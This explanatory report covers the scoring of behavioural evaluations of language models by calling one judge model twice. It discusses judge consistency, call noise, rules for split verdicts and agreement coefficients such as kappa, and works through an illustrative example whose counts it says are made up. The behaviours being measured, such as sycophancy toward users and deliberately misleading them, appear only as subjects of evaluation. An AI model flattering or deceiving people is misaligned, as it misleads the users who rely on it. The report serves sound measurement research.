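# Scoring behavioural evaluations with two calls to one LLM judge: reliability, statistical power and small prompt sets

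## What is a double-judge behavioural evaluation?

A behavioural evaluation measures how often a large language model behaves in a particular way, such as flattering users, misleading them or refusing requests. A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to text. A researcher gives the model being studied, the target model, a set of test prompts and collects its answers. A second language model, the judge model, then labels each answer as showing the behaviour or not. In a double-judge evaluation, the judge labels every answer twice. Researchers use such evaluations to compare models, and to compare prompting methods, which are different instructions given to the same target model.

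Behavioural evaluations cover a wide range of behaviours, including sycophancy, deception and refusal. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) covers 37 behaviours with 904 scenarios. In one scenario, a user defends a business plan with flawed economics by mentioning experience at a startup accelerator. The target model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it defers to the user's credentials without new evidence. Deferring in this way is sycophancy. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) uses the term for answers that adopt the user's belief or framing without an independent assessment. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as systematically misleading someone to serve an aim other than informing them, which excludes honest mistakes. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) counts every answer that withholds the requested content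 as a refusal, even a reply that the passage in question does not contain the information.

### Why no answer key exists

A short program can mark a mathematics test because the right answers are known. A behavioural label depends on more than the words of the answer. For example, the same false sentence is a deception if the target model had the truth available and an error if it did not. Asad and colleagues gave 600 answers to four judge models under one set of scoring rules. Pairs of judges agreed on between 69.5% and 89.8% of the answers, and there were no true labels to settle the disagreements. Personal advice poses a different difficulty because many of the dilemmas that Huang and colleagues use have no single correct reply.

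The same gap exists for whole models. In *Bloom*, which describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic for generating behavioural evaluations, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody generally knows how common a behaviour is in a given model. They therefore instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and checked whether the scores rose above those of uninstructed models. The scores rose for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often.

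Text matching only partly works for scoring answers to factual questions. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) uses trivia questions in which the user states a known falsehood, so a program can search for answers that contain it. But an answer may mention the falsehood in order to reject it, or the target model may give the same false answer to a neutral question, when no user is pressing it. Tang and Khanna count an answer as deceptive only if it adopts the user's claim and the model's answers to the neutral question do not, and they use a language model, Claude, to apply that rule. Text matching is even less reliable for refusals. Glass and Miron tested a widely used list of refusal phrases on a large body of training data. The list caught 4.1% of the noncompliant answers that human annotators had identified, and most of the answers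 it flagged were compliant, because phrases like "I cannot" also appear in helpful text.

Human readers could make these distinctions, but Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, note that human scoring is slow and expensive and often shows low agreement between annotators. They also note that the older automatic measures, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text, fail on open-ended tasks. A judge model can read free text at almost any scale; Glass and Miron's project needed 21 million classifications. Its verdicts also tend to resemble human ones. Huang and colleagues' judge matched manual labels on 86.4% of 500 answers. But the resemblance can be shallower than such a figure suggests. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.84 between human and judge scores, yet when both marked which specific failings a conversation showed, their choices barely overlapped.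 *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) makes the more general point that a score describes a whole measurement pipeline, including but not limited to the target model.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

In pointwise judging, the judge model scores a single answer. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a template for each, one for a score from 1 to 10 and one for a comparison of "Response A" with "Response B". Pointwise scales vary, and researchers often split them into two categories. Gupta and colleagues count a behaviour as present from 7 out of 10 upwards, and Petrova and Burden treat 4 out of 5 as a pass. Others ask the judge for a yes or no instead of a score.

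Pointwise and pairwise scoring can give different impressions of the same answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) took 29 questions with two good answers each and presented every pair to two judge models 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average pointwise scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was distinguishable from chance. In pairwise mode the same judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for their question. A forced choice produces a winner even when the answers are about equally good. It also doesn't show how strongly either answer exhibits the behaviour: if both are sycophantic, a pairwise verdict records only which one is less so. Pointwise yes/no labels measure more directly how often a behaviour occurs under each prompting method.

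### Four designs that go by the same name

A report that "two judges" scored every answer may describe any of four arrangements.

The simplest version sends the same answer to the same judge model twice, with identical judge instructions and settings, so that any change of verdict comes from the judge's own run-to-run variation. The share of verdicts that change is the test-retest disagreement. It can be large even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare 500 fixed pairs of answers at that setting, and 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed on an identical rerun. Disagreement was small in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), where GPT-5.1 graded two sets of 30 items for lying, three times each, with only one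 inconsistent label.

A researcher may instead keep the judge model and change its instructions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this with a standard rubric, a strict one that rejects an answer for any material error, and one that tells the judge to check the evidence first. Disagreement then reflects both run-to-run variation and the change in wording, so the researcher also needs reruns with unchanged instructions to separate the two. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed, only 6.7 percentage points more than changed when the two versions were simply rerun. Some similar two-pass designs produce only one verdict. In Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues' *FIGS* (2026), the first pass scores a conversation for sycophancy. The second pass receives that score, cannot change it, and lists which rules the target model broke.

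Reversing the order of the two answers is possible only in pairwise judging. It guards against position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Yagubyan found that one judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Reversing the order exposes this bias, which would look like agreement if both calls used the same order. Arena-Hard, the benchmark that Yorke studied, has this reversal built in, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts.

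Finally, the two calls may go to different models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label every answer for sycophancy and adds a third model when they disagree, which happened in 23.2% of single-turn cases and 19.8% of multi-turn ones. Different models can also disagree in a consistent direction, which repeated calls to one model would not reveal. In *Pander Score* (2026), one of the two judges scored every target model 6 to 34 points higher than the other did on one of the two measures, although the ranking of the models stayed stable.

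The rest of this report is mainly about the repeated identical call, and "double-judge setup" refers to that design unless another is named. It is the easiest of the four designs to add to an existing evaluation because it needs no new rubric or second model, but its results are also the easiest to overinterpret.

### A running example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether prompting method B makes a target model less sycophantic than method A. Method A is a plain system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), and method B adds a request to correct the user's mistakes. The researcher writes 40 test prompts and collects one answer to each prompt with each method, for a total of 80 answers. A judge model labels every answer yes or no for sycophancy, then labels them all again with identical instructions. The counts below are made up.

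On the first call, 12 of the answers under A are sycophantic and 10 of those under B, or 30% against 25%. Because both methods face the same prompts, the researcher can also line the answers up prompt by prompt:

| First call | B sycophantic | B not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sycophantic | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| A not sycophantic | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

B does better than A on 5 prompts and worse on 3. These 8 prompts are discordant, meaning the two methods receive different labels on them. On the other 32, A and B receive the same label.

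The second call changes few verdicts. Across the 80 answers the judge returns yes both times for 19 and no both times for 55, and it splits on 6:

| All 80 answers | Second call: yes | Second call: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call: yes | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| First call: no | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 22 | 58 | 80 |

The first call gave 22 yeses (12 under A and 10 under B), and the second call repeated 19 of them. Of the six splits, three therefore went from yes to no and three from no to yes. Raw agreement is 74 out of 80, which agreement coefficients adjust for the matches expected by chance.

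Evaluations of this size appear in published work. Tang and Khanna had Claude judge the same 40 sycophancy items for several versions of each of two models. On one model, the original version endorsed the user's false claim in 11 answers, a version with one kind of extra training in 14, and a version with another kind in 1. The drop from 11 to 1 is clear, but the difference between 11 and 14 is like the one in the running example. Their second judging pass, over 47 answers that the text-matching program had flagged, agreed with the first on 42. They report that they did not compare the judgements with human labels.

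### Three sources of chance variation

If the researcher reran the whole evaluation, the counts would differ even if A, B and the target model stayed the same.

One reason is the choice of test prompts. The 40 prompts represent all the prompts of that kind that the researcher might have written, and prompts differ greatly in how often they elicit the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that some consistently elicited the behaviour and others consistently did not. A set that happens to contain more prompts that elicit the behaviour will show a higher rate.

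The target model's answer varies too. In the same experiment, the scenarios with middling scores were unstable, and small differences in the interaction could change the result in either direction. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reran a small set of scenarios in which a user strongly challenges the model, five times on each of three target models, and found that the labels were between 88.6% and 96.7% stable on average. Setting the temperature to zero does not necessarily help. Tang and Khanna ran one model twice at temperature zero on 300 mathematics problems, changing only how the computation was divided between processors, and just 5 of the written solutions matched word for word.

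The result also depends on which verdict the judge happened to return, more so with some judge models than others. When Gupta and colleagues had several judges score 50 transcripts five times each, the Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably.

A second judge call addresses only this last source. Both calls score the same 80 answers to the same 40 prompts, so their agreement doesn't show what the scores would have been with other prompts or new answers.

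### Standard error, confidence interval, significance and power

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the average estimate over endless repetitions of the evaluation. For A's rate of 30% on 40 prompts, it is about 7 percentage points. This figure includes chance variation from the choice of prompts, the answers and the judge's verdicts, because each label depends on all three. It does not include mistakes that the judge would make every time.

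A confidence interval expresses the standard error as a range. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. For A's rate, the interval runs from roughly 16% to 44%, just under two standard errors either side of the estimate. Researchers can also calculate an interval by resampling. Yorke repeatedly drew prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. The middle 95% of the 20,000 results gave an interval of 18.4% to 24.1% for the test-retest disagreement of 21.2%.

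A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if the two methods did not differ. In that case, each of the 8 discordant prompts would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. Eight tosses give a split of 5 to 3 or more uneven about 73% of the time. This probability is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%, so the running example is far from significant. This does not show that A and B are equal, because the evaluation may have had little chance of detecting a difference.

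Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a true difference of a stated size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Power rises with the number of test prompts and the size of the difference, so an evaluation can have high power to detect a fall in sycophancy from 30% to almost nothing but very little to detect a fall from 30% to 25%. If power were 10% for the smaller fall, nine out of ten such evaluations would miss a real improvement.

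## What is gained by asking the same judge model twice?

A second identical call shows how much a judge's verdicts vary between calls, and averaging the two calls reduces that variation. Averaging does not correct mistakes that the judge makes on both calls. The gain therefore depends on how often the judge's verdict changes between calls, and published rates range from near zero to more than a third of verdicts.

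### How often judges contradict themselves

Yagubyan found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, but the rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. On eight to ten of the 29 questions, the judge never changed its verdict, while on another eight, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the majority. The rate reached 56% on one reasoning question, which is possible because ties counted as a third outcome.

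This kind of dissent rate understates test-retest disagreement. If a judge prefers one answer on 80% of calls and the other on 20%, the dissent rate is 20%, but two calls will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so position bias accounts for some of the changes.

Yorke's figure of 21.2% measures test-retest disagreement more directly, although it compares averages over both answer orders. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other, and the other changes were into or out of a tie. The total score changed little across three runs, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out.

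Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available judge models three times each and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with an article, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose between two chatbot conversations. Even the steadiest judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

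Other judges are far more consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran four judge models ten times at temperature zero on two large sets of pairwise comparisons. Two runs disagreed on as few as 0.13% of the comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5 and as many as 9.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judge models 880 items from four tasks and repeated the requests unchanged. Agreement between identical requests ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the judge and the task, and was at least 99% in 33 of the 98 combinations measured. The running example's disagreement rate of 7.5% (6 splits in 80 answers) is unremarkable by these standards.

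### A rank correlation of 0.40 between identical requests

In their September 2026 audit, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) report the most alarming figure, a median rank correlation of 0.40 between repeats of the same requests (1 would mean the same order every time, and 0 no relation). They had set a pass mark of 0.90 before collecting any data.

Zhu and Zhang had a model write four step-by-step solutions to each arithmetic problem. The judge model read part or all of each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. They then repeated the requests to the judge for a subset of the problems and checked whether its estimates ranked the four solutions in the same order.

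The median change in the probabilities themselves was only 0.007, but that was enough to reorder candidates whose probabilities were so close. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, and the two closest probabilities in a group typically differed by less than a billionth. When half of each solution was visible, which gave the judge more basis for telling them apart, the median correlation was 0.77. The figure of 0.40 therefore describes how a judge ranks near-identical candidates, not how reliable its scores are in general.

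In a second experiment, the disagreement rate between repeated calls depended heavily on what was counted. Zhu and Zhang asked a judge to rank ten candidates and resent 100 such requests, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. The complete ranking changed in 22 cases and the top candidate in 5, while 1.4% of the pairwise orderings within the rankings changed.

### Why the rates differ so much

Judges change their verdicts mostly on close calls. When Yorke reran the default setup, the outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts that another run had scored as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with a wide margin. Ayyagari found the same concentration. Over ten runs on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of the comparisons, but on those comparisons any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Yorke and Yagubyan both chose to compare answers of similar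 quality, which helps explain their high rates of changed verdicts. In a sycophancy evaluation, the two calls would rarely disagree if the target model plainly flatters the user or firmly corrects them, but would often disagree if it hedges.

A judge's consistency also depends on the form of the verdict. Two equally good answers give it no stable basis for choosing between them, while a yes/no question with a clear criterion often has an obvious answer. A scale with more steps also has more boundaries where a verdict can change between calls. In the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-8B agreed with itself on 91% of yes/no judgements of whether a statement was true, but on only 73% of ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The task made little difference for Llama 3 8B, which agreed with itself on at least 98% of the items in every task.

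Asking the judge to reason before it answers may make it less consistent. The setups in which Yorke requested reasoning first changed between 17.7% and 21.2% of their outcomes on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% for setups that requested only the label. This may be because each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so a small early difference can grow into a different argument and a different verdict. But the label-only instructions also dropped other steps, such as checking the answers for errors under the default criteria, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The steadier judge called a tie on 43.5% of the prompts, compared with 18.5% for the default setup, and Yorke had no correct labels to show which was better.

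### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Setting the temperature to zero helps some judge models much more than others. It reduced Yagubyan's dissent rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five judge models score a company chatbot's answers ten times at temperature one and ten times at zero. At zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash became almost perfectly consistent and the two GPT-4o models became steadier, while the two Claude models improved little and in some cases varied more. Average scores were about the same at both settings.

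The usual explanation for the remaining variation is how companies serve their models. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two possible next words are almost equally probable, that difference can decide which one the model writes.

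Zhu and Zhang's results fit this account. Further replays of their ranking requests agreed about as often across days (80.0%) as within a single day (80.5%), which counted against their first suspicion that the provider had changed the model overnight. Four providers showed similar variation. Running a model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result at any batch size, reduced the variation only while the server was quiet. When other requests arrived at the same time, disagreement rose more than eightfold. Ayyagari's experiment measured the variation without isolating its cause, so Ayyagari more cautiously treats batching as a hypothesis.

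How consistently a judge model repeats its ratings can depend as much on the software around it as on the model itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of repeated items when they called it directly, but on only 68.4% when they used an agent harness, a program that sent the model fifty items at a time and did not let them set the temperature. A published repeat rate for a judge model is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the calls in the researcher's own setup.

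### Persistent judge error and call noise

A simple model separates the errors that a second call can reduce from those it cannot:

score = true value + persistent judge error + call noise

The true value is the score the answer deserves under the evaluation's definition of the behaviour. Persistent judge error is the part of the judge's mistake that recurs whenever it scores the same answer with the same instructions. Call noise is the part that varies from call to call and averages to zero over many calls.

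Suppose a target model praises a flawed business plan and adds one mild caveat. The answer deserves 8 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the judge gives too much credit for the caveat and scores it 5 on average. The persistent error is −3. Individual calls might return 4, 5 or 6 because of call noise. Averaging more calls brings the result closer to 5 but doesn't remove the persistent error.

Persistent error often comes from the judge's instructions. In a study by Zhu and Zhang, an early version of the judge answered A or B, with one letter meaning "correct". When they swapped the letters' meanings, the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation of −0.63, so the judge's answers depended partly on the letters. Repeating the calls without swapping the meanings would not have exposed this, because the same preference would have affected every call.

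Ordinary rewording has a smaller effect of the same kind. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a judge agreed with itself when the prompt was repeated exactly and when it was replaced by an equivalent wording. On average, agreement was lower with rewording than with exact repetition by 18.1 percentage points for coherence ratings, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. More than half of the effect on coherence ratings disappeared when they reduced the five-point scale to two categories. More drastic changes can also shift the overall result. Yorke's switch from the default instructions to the label-only version changed 41.6% of the outcomes and lowered the total score by 4.1 points, whereas unchanged reruns differed by only about one point. If a researcher calls the judge twice with the same wording, any tendency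 that wording creates will be present in both calls.

A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses 977 exam essays to calculate how many times each judge model must score an essay to reach a reliability of 0.80, where 1 means no random variation. Llama 4 Maverick needed only one scoring, yet the average of three of its scorings had a typical error of 165 points on a 1,000-point scale.

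### The effective number of judges

The benefit of a second call can be calculated using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let P be the variance of the persistent judge error across answers and C the variance of the call noise. If the persistent error and the call noise are unrelated, the error variance of a single call is P + C.

Averaging two calls about the same answer halves the variance of the call noise, from C to C/2, because the noise is independent between calls. The variance of the persistent error remains P, because that error is the same in both calls. The total error variance therefore falls from P + C to P + C/2. With P = 3 and C = 1, for example, it falls from 4 to 3.5, and even an unlimited number of calls could not bring it below 3.

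Dividing the error variance of a single call by that of the average gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of judges with fully independent errors that would be equally precise. The answer depends on r, the correlation between the errors of the two calls. Because the calls share only the persistent part, r = P/(P + C). Substituting this into the ratio gives:

effective number of judges = (P + C)/(P + C/2) = 2/(1 + r)

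Two calls count as two judges if their errors are independent (r = 0) and as one judge if their errors are identical (r = 1). In the example with P = 3 and C = 1, r is 0.75, so the effective number of judges is 2/1.75, or about 1.14. The second call therefore adds the equivalent of about one seventh of a judge.

For k calls, the formula is k/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.75, ten calls are equivalent to 1.29 independent judges, and more calls cannot raise this above 1.33. Using different judge models can lower r, but often by less than one might hope. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an analysis by Kohli in which nine leading judge models from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information, which corresponds to an r of about 0.44 in the formula.

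To estimate r, a researcher needs correct labels for at least some of the answers, for example from careful human readers, in addition to the two identical calls. The correlation between the two sets of scores is no substitute for r, because the scores also agree when the judge is right both times. The researcher can, however, estimate the size of C from the two calls alone.

### Estimating call noise from yes/no labels

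Suppose the judge has probability q of flagging a particular answer as sycophantic on each call. The probability that the first call flags it and the second does not is q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. The two calls therefore disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).

With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the variance of a single label around its long-run average q is q(1 − q), which is half the chance that two calls disagree. This holds for every answer and therefore for the average over all answers, so half the observed disagreement rate estimates C.

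In the running example, the call-noise variance is half the 7.5% disagreement rate, or 0.0375. This estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 3% to 15%. It also depends on the calls being independent. If the provider stores recent replies and returns one for the second request, the judge will look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari suggests adding a short meaningless string to each prompt to prevent this.

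The same disagreement rate can arise in different ways. The judge might have a 4% chance of departing from its usual verdict on each answer. Or it might be completely consistent on 68 answers and equally likely to give either verdict on the other 12, so that the two calls would disagree on six of those on average. Ayyagari's ten runs look more like the second case, because most comparisons never changed and a minority changed often. If the running example resembles them, the calls agreed only by chance on about six of the 74 answers where their verdicts matched.

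We can also use the estimate of C to calculate how much the second call improves the comparison between prompting methods A and B. On the first call alone, the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 7.0 points, calculated from the 8 discordant prompts. The variance of the difference on a single prompt is about 0.198, of which call noise contributes 2 × 0.0375 = 0.075 because each prompt involves two answers. Averaging two calls halves that contribution and lowers the standard error to about 6.3 points.

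Here is how that compares with the alternatives:

| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 40 prompts, one call per answer | 7.0 points |
| 40 prompts, two calls per answer | 6.3 points |
| 40 prompts, unlimited calls per answer | 5.5 points |
| 80 prompts, one call per answer | 5.0 points |

Doubling the number of prompts requires as many judge calls as calling the judge twice, plus 80 more answers from the target model. It improves precision more than any number of judge calls on the original 40 prompts would, because it also reduces the variation from the choice of prompts and from the target model's answers.

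Ayyagari reached a similar conclusion with real data. On one 500-prompt benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate. Six pairs were still unresolved in a simulation where the judge's verdicts did not vary between calls. Nearly all of the uncertainty about the ranking came from the limited set of prompts, even though individual verdicts changed between runs.

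### What to do with split verdicts

A researcher who calls the judge twice needs a rule for answers on which the two verdicts differ. The rule affects the judge's sensitivity, the share of sycophantic answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-sycophantic answers it clears.

Averaging the two calls counts a split as half a yes. In the running example, the 19 double yeses and 6 splits add up to 22, the same total as on each call separately. Averaging does not change the expected sensitivity and specificity, but it reduces the noise around them. Because the labels can be 0, ½ or 1, the analysis has to use the average difference per prompt instead of counting discordant prompts.

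Flagging an answer if either call returns yes raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Flagging it only if both calls return yes does the reverse. Among the truly sycophantic answers, let s be the judge's sensitivity on one call and d the share on which the two calls disagree. Half of the disagreements have the yes on the first call, so the share with two yeses is s − d/2. Adding all the disagreements gives the share with at least one yes, s + d/2. The either-call rule therefore raises sensitivity by d/2, and the both-calls rule lowers it by d/2. Specificity moves the opposite way, by half the disagreement rate among the answers that are not sycophantic.

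A third call on the split answers breaks the tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote over three calls on every answer, because a third verdict cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. In the running example, it takes 6 extra calls instead of 80. But it moves each label towards the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. A majority of three is right 78% of the time if the judge is right about an answer on 70% of calls, but 22% of the time if the judge is right on 30% of calls.

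The table below applies the rules to the running example. It assumes that a single call has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and that the two calls disagree on 7.5% of the answers in each group.

| Rule | Yeses out of 80 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 22 | 85% | 95% |
| Average of two calls | 22 | 85% | 95% |
| Yes if either call says yes | 25 | 88.8% | 91.3% |
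| Yes only if both calls say yes | 19 | 81.3% | 98.8% |
| Third call on splits | 19 to 25 | 81.3% to 88.8% | 91.3% to 98.8% |

The best rule depends on the purpose. If people will review every flagged answer, flagging on a yes from either call makes sense because they can discard the false alarms. If a single flagged answer would count as evidence of serious misconduct, requiring a yes from both calls is safer. For comparing two prompting methods, averaging is the natural default because it makes the judge neither stricter nor more lenient.

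The researcher should choose the rule for combining the two calls before seeing the labels. In the running example, flagging on either call adds the 3 answers that went from no to yes. If all 3 came from A, the difference between the methods would grow from 5 to 12.5 percentage points. If all 3 came from B, B would look worse than A by 2.5 points. Requiring two yeses could move the difference over the same range. A researcher who tried every rule and reported the most favourable result could easily present noise between the calls as an effect.

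### How much accuracy improves in practice

Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, tested repeated calls on questions where the best answer was already known. Each question came with one good answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and its judgement of a question counted as correct only if the good answer had the highest score outright. Accuracy over about 1,730 questions rose with the number of scores that Lail averaged for each answer:

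| Calls per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% |
| 2 | 77.3% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 8 | 81.5% |

The second call thus accounts for more than half of the improvement from eight calls. Even at temperature zero, eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit for a double-judge setup, because ties counted as wrong. Two answers often receive the same whole-number score, but averages over several calls rarely match exactly, and the number of ties fell from 353 with one call to 77 with eight. If every tie had been between the good answer and one other, and a coin toss had settled each, accuracy would have been about 82% with one call and 84% with eight. On that assumption, all but about two percentage points of the improvement came from breaking ties, which was most of it. Yes/no labels for single answers involve no such ties, so a second call cannot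 help by breaking them.

Haldar and Hockenmaier provide a closer comparison, since their judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent and they could check the labels against human ones. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. Turning off random sampling made each judge's verdicts repeatable, but accuracy was slightly lower than in an average single run.

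It can take many calls to find out which verdict a judge usually gives. In Yagubyan's data, a single call matched the majority of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 calls to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, 90% required 15 calls, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Extra calls help least where the judge detects almost no difference. Zhu and Zhang simulated up to 500 samples for each measurement in their ranking experiment, or 748,000 calls in total. The median rank correlation rose only to 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated experiments reached the pass mark of 0.90.

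Repeated calls also do not remove a judge's consistent preferences. Lail compared GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on the same questions. One call to the smaller model picked the same winner as the larger model's eight-call average on 65.1% of questions. Five calls raised this to 77.5%, but eight raised it only to 78.7%, so the two models still disagreed on about a fifth of the questions.

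## How is agreement between two judge calls measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers that get the same label from both calls. But two calls can often agree by chance, especially if nearly all answers get one particular label. Several coefficients compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. They define chance agreement differently, and their values can differ by 0.3 or more on the same labels.

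### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

For yes/no labels, the formula for raw agreement is:

raw agreement = (answers with two yeses + answers with two noes) / all answers

The running example has 19 double yeses and 55 double noes among 80 answers, so raw agreement is 74/80, or 92.5%.

To see how much of this chance could explain, suppose the two calls were unrelated but each still returned yes for 22 of the 80 answers, or 27.5%. Both would say yes on 7.6% of the answers (0.275 × 0.275) and no on 52.6% (0.725 × 0.725). They would agree on 60.1% of the answers without any consistency in the judge. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the observed agreement gets from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

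kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the running example, kappa is (0.925 − 0.601)/(1 − 0.601), or about 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa is closely related to the call noise of the previous section. Let p be the share of yes labels, assumed equal on both calls, and C the call-noise variance, which is half the disagreement rate. Raw agreement is then 1 − 2C and chance agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Substituting both into the formula gives:

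kappa = 1 − C / (p(1 − p))

The denominator p(1 − p) is the total variance of the labels, so kappa is the share of that variance that does not come from call noise. In the running example, kappa is 1 − 0.0375/0.199, again 0.81. Kappa therefore depends on both how consistent the judge is and how much the answers differ, so a low value can mean that the judge is noisy or that the answers are nearly all alike.

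### How precise the estimate is

Kappa's standard error is approximately the standard error of raw agreement divided by 1 − chance agreement. Here that is 0.029/0.399, or 0.074, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.96. The interval is wide because so few answers split. With the same share of yeses, two more splits would have lowered kappa to 0.75 and two fewer would have raised it to 0.87.

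Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 80 answers as independent when they come from only 40 prompts. A prompt that leads to a hedged answer under one prompting method may do so under the other, and the two judge calls may then disagree on both answers. If disagreements always came in such pairs, the 80 answers would carry only as much information as 40, and the interval would widen to about 0.61 to 1. The actual precision probably lies between these two cases. A researcher can account for the pairing by resampling whole prompts, keeping all four labels for a prompt together, and recalculating kappa each time.

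### Coefficients for ratings and for more than two calls

Ordinary kappa is a poor fit for ratings because it treats all disagreements as equal. On a scale from 0 to 3, it counts a 2 and a 3 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 and a 3. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight, usually in proportion to the square of the gap between the scores. A gap of three points then has a weight of 1, a gap of two has 4/9 and a gap of one has 1/9. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance. Because small gaps have little weight, it can be high even when the two calls often give different scores.

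Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but works for any number of calls, for missing labels, and for categories, ranks or numbers. It suits designs with three or more calls per answer. For two sets of yes/no labels, alpha is usually close to kappa, and in the running example it is also 0.81. Alpha is lower than kappa when one set has clearly more yeses than the other, because its chance level is based on all the labels pooled.

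The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical scores. It is the variance between answers divided by the total variance, including the variation between calls. One version measures absolute agreement and another measures consistency, which ignores a constant difference between the two sets of scores. If a second judge gave every answer one point more than the first, consistency would be perfect but absolute agreement would not. Rank correlations such as Spearman's also ignore a constant difference.

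### High agreement, low kappa

Suppose a judge labels 100 answers twice for a rare behaviour. It returns no both times for 92 answers and yes both times for 2. The two calls disagree on the other 6, with each call returning yes for 3 of them. Raw agreement is therefore 94%. Each call flags 5 answers in total, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), which is only about 0.37.

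If the behaviour is instead common, with 47 double yeses, 47 double noes and the same 6 splits, raw agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.88. The call noise is 0.03 in both cases, which is a small part of the label variance of 0.25 in the balanced set but most of the 0.0475 in the set where the behaviour is rare.

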